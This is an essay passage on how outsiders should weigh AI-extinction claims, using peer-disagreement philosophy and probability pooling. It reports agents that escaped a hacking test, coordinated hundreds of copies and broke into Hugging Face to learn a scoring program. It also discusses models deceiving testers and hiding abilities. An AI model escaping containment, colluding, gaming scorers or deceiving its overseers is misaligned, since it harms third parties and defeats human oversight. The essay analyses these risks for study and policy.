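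One important difference is that AI companies keep building more capable models, while nobody has built a series of improving assemblers. Parts of the claim about control therefore become testable every year. If the methods that control today's models keep working on stronger ones, the specialists should become less worried. That evidence would be weaker if a model hid its abilities during tests, and the most important test may be one that people can't repeat after a failure.

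The specialists' evidence on the means of harm (C) comes mostly from fields that already have good measurements. For example, a virologist can test whether an AI's laboratory instructions work. It would be a good sign if biologists and security researchers came to rely on the specialists' findings in their own work, as paleontologists now rely on the asteroid impact. But their agreement that AI could help an attacker would still be weak evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone.

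The asteroid case offers some mixed evidence about how institutions respond (D). Congress asked NASA for a plan within about a year of the first real publicity, but the search took two more decades even though it was cheap and no industry stood to lose by it. Restrictions on AI would cost powerful companies a great deal. On the other hand, people had never seen a large impact on Earth, while AI is already in daily use and the press reports its failures. A single case can't show which of these differences matters more.

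### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

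Specialists had predicted this sort of thing. No one had told the agents to attack another company, but doing so helped them with their task, and the barriers around them failed to contain them. Coxon's phrase "warning shots" implies that more capable systems would do the same with worse results.

Critics such as Breakthrough Journal instead blame the setup, including the training that rewarded cheating and the missing safeguards. They argue that the test was badly run and that better security would have prevented what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise treat swarms of agents as a problem for security researchers, not as a step toward extinction.

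The break-in is strong evidence against the view that current models could not coordinate, or would stay inside a test environment by default. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because both sides could have expected something like it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an incident of this kind by 2026 had a 90% chance if superintelligence will escape control, and a 60% chance if AI will remain an ordinary engineering problem. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who put the chance of losing control at 10% should raise it to about 14%, and a skeptic who put it at 0.1% should raise it to about 0.15%. Both sides can learn from the same event and still disagree widely.

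The comet that hit Jupiter had a similar effect on the asteroid debate. Chapman notes that Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often than the Earth, so astronomers learned little from the crash about our own risk. It changed public opinion because people could see what an impact does. Astronomers could, however, convert Jupiter's impact rate into the Earth's, while nobody knows how to estimate the probability of human extinction from a break-in by 700 agents.

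Further experiments would do more to separate the two explanations than another argument about what happened in July. An outside institute could run the same models in a sealed copy of the test, first with the safeguards restored, then without the training that rewarded cheating, and then with a task that is possible to finish. The results would strongly support the critics' explanation if the attacks stopped once the safeguards were restored, and the specialists' explanation if the attacks continued and became more frequent in stronger models.

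### Four cases chosen with hindsight

Two of these four groups turned out to be right, but the share among all small groups that warned of a disaster could be far below half. People remember these four because of how they ended or how long they lasted. Most such groups left no association, journal or magazine debate, so nobody counts them.

The marks have the same weakness, since they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. The four fields differ in dozens of ways, so anyone could find a few differences that fit the outcomes. A fairer study would list every small group that was warning of a catastrophe in, say, 1980, and have people score each one on the marks without knowing what happened later. Without such a study, we can't tell how well repeatable measurements or support from neighboring sciences predicted which groups were right.

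The date of the comparison also matters. In 1975, 34 years after Watson's warning, an observer would have found a few remarks about asteroids, a student project at MIT and some science fiction. By these measures, asteroid research would have looked about as weak as molecular nanotechnology does now.

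## How to weight specialist claims against wider opinion

A legislator who hears Hubinger's 10% today has to decide how much weight to give AI-risk specialists, AI researchers at large and superforecasters without knowing how the dispute will end. An observer in 1975 who wondered whether to believe the astronomers was in the same position. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally good judges look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

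### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, according to which each of them should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. The philosopher Brian Weatherson names David Christensen and Richard Feldman as other defenders.

In Elga's main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races by eye and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them may reasonably be 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about seventy times and was the better judge, without having checked any of the races. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks she should have been only 50% confident each time.

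The view allows for unusual circumstances. In an example of Christensen's, two friends work out their shares of a modest dinner bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably trust her own answer, because before doing the sum she would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer looked crazy. But this reasoning fails if the second friend finds $28 just as crazy and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind. Many people on both sides of the AI debate find the other side's estimates ridiculous. By Elga's reasoning, that feeling should count for little unless it has proved reliable before.

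Steadfast philosophers think that a person may sometimes keep her opinion, or move only a little, when a peer disagrees. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view, on which peers should split the difference, makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it and says 70%, and another misreads it and says 90%. On the equal weight view, they can reasonably settle on 80%, though neither had a good reason for a high number before. Two colleagues in a small field could confirm each other's mistakes in this way, whether both are worried about AI or both are complacent.

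This dispute matters more to Hubinger than to the legislator. He knows the technical evidence, so he has to decide whether the superforecasters' low figure should change his estimate. On Kelly's view, that depends partly on how well he first assessed the evidence. The legislator can't assess it, and Kelly accepts that an outsider who knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80% can reasonably settle on 50%.

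### The case for modesty

In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, argues that on almost every subject a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of any one peer. If Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who knows trees equally well, thinks 40%, both should say 60%. When other people know much more, one's own opinion should count for almost nothing, just as someone who can read an atomic clock should ignore a sundial.

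Lewis's rule is to find the experts best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe. Hanania reports that the 25th percentile of researchers' answers in the December 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%. Lewis's rule therefore counts against both confident alarm and confident dismissal.

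Lewis also warns that finding a fault in the experts does not make the critic a better judge, since she may have the same fault or worse ones. Even if she shows that one group is too biased to trust, some other group usually still knows more than she does. A reader who decides that the specialists are self-selected and insular should therefore turn to AI researchers at large or to superforecasters before her own hunch. Both groups' median estimates of the risk are above zero.

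Modesty seems to refute itself, because few philosophers endorse a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to the others and become less modest. Lewis admits that he has no complete answer and makes an exception for the question of modesty itself. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, makes a similar exception, arguing that it is consistent to defer to others on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

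A more practical worry is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. Lewis's answer is for each person to keep two estimates, one from her own reading of the evidence and one that she believes after taking everyone else's opinion into account. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who does something similar. Sumner argues for his own economic theories, but says that if economists like him became dictators, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own." A specialist could likewise spend her career on a danger that she personally puts at 30%, while telling a minister that the overall estimate among informed people is lower.

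Lewis thinks people should usually publish their own impression, because figures that already include other people's opinions lead to double counting. Suppose Beatrice has moved from 40% to 60% out of respect for Adam's 80%. If Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages it with their figures, he gets 60%, but the average of the three original impressions is 53%. A reader who commented on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. The more each person deferred to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. A survey of AI risk that doesn't ask for people's own impressions may collect many answers that, like Beatrice's 60%, already include other people's opinions.

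### Who counts as a peer

The legislator still has to work out who the peers are. Elga says he has no general answer to how far someone should trust a given adviser, and one of his examples shows why the question is hard. Ann and Beth hold opposite political opinions and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment and what part rights play in ethics. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong and does not count her as a peer.

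Elga uses the example to show that the equal weight view would not force people to give up all their controversial convictions. But it also means that people tend to count those who already agree with them as peers. Pinker and a specialist can each discount the other because of their views on intelligence, and both can claim to follow the equal weight view. If an outsider asks either of them who is competent, they will probably name people who share their views.

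One way around this is to consider only the related disputes that events have settled. For example, Alexander's better predictions about language models give an outsider a fair reason to trust him more than Pinker on the pace of AI. Nobody has settled whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate, so an outsider shouldn't trust either man less for his view on that question.

### A procedure for outsiders

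The legislator needs a way to judge competence that doesn't assume the disputed conclusion. She can take the following steps with any claim from a small group of specialists.

1. Split the claim into parts that different people could know about. Lewis gives the example of early doubts about space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration that a spacecraft would need, but astronomers were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. Someone who took the whole question to astronomers could have got the wrong answer.

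2. For each part, ask who finds out when they are wrong. People who get quick and repeated feedback deserve most of the weight on that part. If nobody gets any, no group's confidence should count for much.

3. Ask how much the group would agree if the claim were false. The number of members who changed their minds after joining is a better guide than the share who are worried.

4. Count opinions that depend on one another as few. Suppose that one specialist's worry multiplies the odds of a real danger by only 1.15, because worried people tend to join the field anyway. If 59 specialists were worried and each opinion were independent evidence, the odds would rise about 3,800-fold, and someone who began at 10% should end above 99%. If shared errors reduce the 59 opinions to the equivalent of two, she should end at about 13%. Lewis, writing for the effective altruist and rationalist communities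 in 2017, complained that they deferred far too much to a few "thought leaders."

5. Look for past predictions that had a probability and a deadline and concerned the same part of the claim. A good record on benchmarks says little about politics.

6. See whether the group answers its best critics, and whether informed outsiders change their minds. In the early 1940s, Lewis supposes, most explosives experts would have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected one. He suggests asking whether members of one group came to agree with the other after they talked. He also passes on an idea for a test, in which a believer and a skeptic pay an expert to read a disputed argument, and whoever wrongly predicted her reaction pays the fee.

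These steps can show the legislator whom to trust most on each part of a claim and how much that trust should change her view, though they won't produce exact weights.

### "Current models sometimes deceive their testers"

The claim that models deceive their testers has a factual part, that models sometimes hide or misstate what they are doing during a test, and an interpretive part, that this is deceit and not just an effect of the test's design. Self-selection is a small problem for the factual part, because researchers get quick feedback and skeptics can repeat a test and read the transcripts. It is a larger problem for estimates of how common the behavior is, because worried researchers choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

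The evidence here comes from several methods, so shared errors are less of a worry. Specialists also predicted misbehavior of this general kind, though they seldom gave probabilities.

Two of the critics' replies accept that the behavior happens or could happen but dispute what it means. Breakthrough Journal blames the way OpenAI trained and tested its agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. The researchers who compared work on scheming to the old studies of language in apes challenge the interpretation more directly.

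The legislator can largely accept the specialists' claim that models sometimes mislead their testers, because a few well-documented cases are enough to support it. She should ask for tests that skeptics helped design before accepting a figure for how often this happens or the claim that models intend it.

### "AI will probably cause extinction this century"

"Probably" means a chance above one half, and most specialists don't claim a chance that high. Even the safety leaders' median estimate was 25%, and their question covered more than extinction by AI. So the legislator can reject this version of the claim without comparing specialists with anyone else.

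If four things must all go wrong, their probabilities have to average at least 84% for the combined probability to exceed 50%. Someone who gives three of them 90% each and the fourth 65% gets only 47%. Human misuse of AI could add to the total probability of extinction, but only if it killed everyone.

The weaker claim that there is a serious chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is harder to judge. Based on feedback and past records, specialists deserve more weight than superforecasters on the pace of AI and less on how institutions respond. Virologists and security researchers deserve most of the weight on the means of harm.

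Nobody gets feedback on their judgments about controlling a superintelligence, so self-selection and shared errors matter most on that question. The specialists' agreement there may deserve only as much weight as a handful of independent opinions. Informed outsiders are divided. Hinton and Bengio became worried, but LeCun and the skeptics in the 2023 project did not.

The legislator has no good reason to adopt the specialists' figure, and she can't cite any large group whose figure is zero. Lewis compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still mostly fail. He would look further into their claims and rely on the consensus in the meantime. There is no consensus on AI risk, but his advice to look further still applies, because an independent investigation can be worth paying for even if the claim is probably wrong.

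### Combining three numbers

Combining the three groups' medians into a single figure can illustrate the method, but the result is not an estimate of the risk, because the groups answered different questions at different dates. The median was 25% for the safety leaders, whose 2026 question covered any cause; 10% for AI researchers, whose 2024 question had no deadline; and 0.38% for superforecasters, whose 2022 question left out disempowerment.

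The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

(25% + 10% + 0.38%) / 3 ≈ 11.8%

The main alternative uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, 10% means 1 to 9, and 0.38% means about 1 to 262. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, is the same as multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root:

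∛(1/3 × 1/9 × 1/262) ≈ 1/19.2

Odds of 1 to 19.2 correspond to a probability of 1/20.2, or about 4.95%.

The legislator may want to give the leaders half as much weight as each of the other groups, because the leaders are the most self-selected. She would then multiply each probability, or each logarithm, by its group's weight before adding them.

| Weights for leaders, researchers and superforecasters | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
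|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.8% | 4.95% |
| 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 9.2% | 3.5% |

The change of weights lowers the result by between a fifth and a third, while the change of method cuts it by more than half. People who argue about which group to trust may therefore be arguing about the less important choice. (This isn't true of extreme weights, since a group that gets all the weight determines the answer under either method.)

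The two methods differ mainly in how they treat figures near zero. If the superforecasters had said 0.038%, the plain average would be 11.7%, almost unchanged, but the log-odds result would fall to 2.4%. If they had said 0%, the log-odds result would be zero whatever the other groups said. The plain average responds more to high figures. If the leaders had said 50%, the plain average would rise to 20%, but the log-odds result would rise only to 7%.

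*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues that a plain average of probabilities is right when one expert has roughly the correct model and nobody knows which one. It also points out that averaging log odds can give inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%.

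Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, study a version that avoids this problem by rescaling the results to add up to 100%. (With only two possible outcomes, this method is the same as averaging log-odds.) But the combined probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are divided, so the probability of extinction could change merely because a survey listed disempowerment separately.

Their paper also gives an example that favors the geometric method. Two people start with the same beliefs about a possibly biased coin, and each watches 100 different tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. If they average their probabilities for each possible bias, they conclude that the coin is probably strongly biased, toward either heads or tails, although their combined evidence of 100 heads in 200 tosses suggests a fair coin. The geometric method gives the belief they would have after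 seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, which correctly favors a fair coin but with less confidence than 200 tosses justify.

Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that averaging log-odds, or taking the median, had beaten the plain average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. People could compare the methods because those questions had known answers, but nobody can do that for forecasts of extinction.

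The choice depends on why the groups disagree. If each has seen a different sample of the same kind of evidence, like the people watching the coin, averaging log-odds has an advantage. If they hold conflicting views of the world and one is roughly right, the plain average fits better. The participants in the 2023 project knew each other's arguments but still started from different assumptions, so their disagreement looks more like the second case.

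Very low figures can also depend on the answer format, as the experiment with "1 in X" answers showed. Averaging log-odds would keep much of that effect in the result. These are reasons to prefer the plain average for extinction, though not very strong ones.

Both methods can fail when people have separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Their combined estimate should be 10%, but any average of their estimates would still be 25%.

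The equal weight view doesn't settle the matter either. In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) found that the most obvious ways to turn it into a formula are untenable under Bayesian probability theory, the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs. An adviser who wants to be accurate would do better to give a minister all three medians and say which question each group answered.

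### How much risk to accept

Knowing how neural networks work doesn't help anyone decide how much risk to accept. Even if everyone agreed that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction, they could disagree about what to do. One official might think no company should impose that risk on people who never consented to it. Another might accept it because AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. A third might count all the people who would never be born, and consider even a 0.1% risk far too high.

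Experts can correct factual mistakes in such arguments. A commenter on Hanania's article thought it was a mistake to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, since an AI able to cure every disease would also be much more capable of killing us. Researchers can examine whether the benefits and the danger do come together. If they do, somebody still has to decide how much danger the benefits are worth. Researchers have no special authority to make that decision, just as an engineer who can estimate how often a dam will fail has no special authority to decide how much risk the people living below it should bear.

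Surveys that ask experts about policy mix factual judgments with value judgments. The AI researchers who told Cybernews that development should slow down drew on both their knowledge of AI and their views on how much risk is acceptable. Hubinger works for a company that builds the technology he warns about. He may have good reasons, such as believing he can make the outcome safer from inside. His research gives him an advantage in judging whether that is true, but his opinion about which risks are worth taking has no more authority than any other citizen's.
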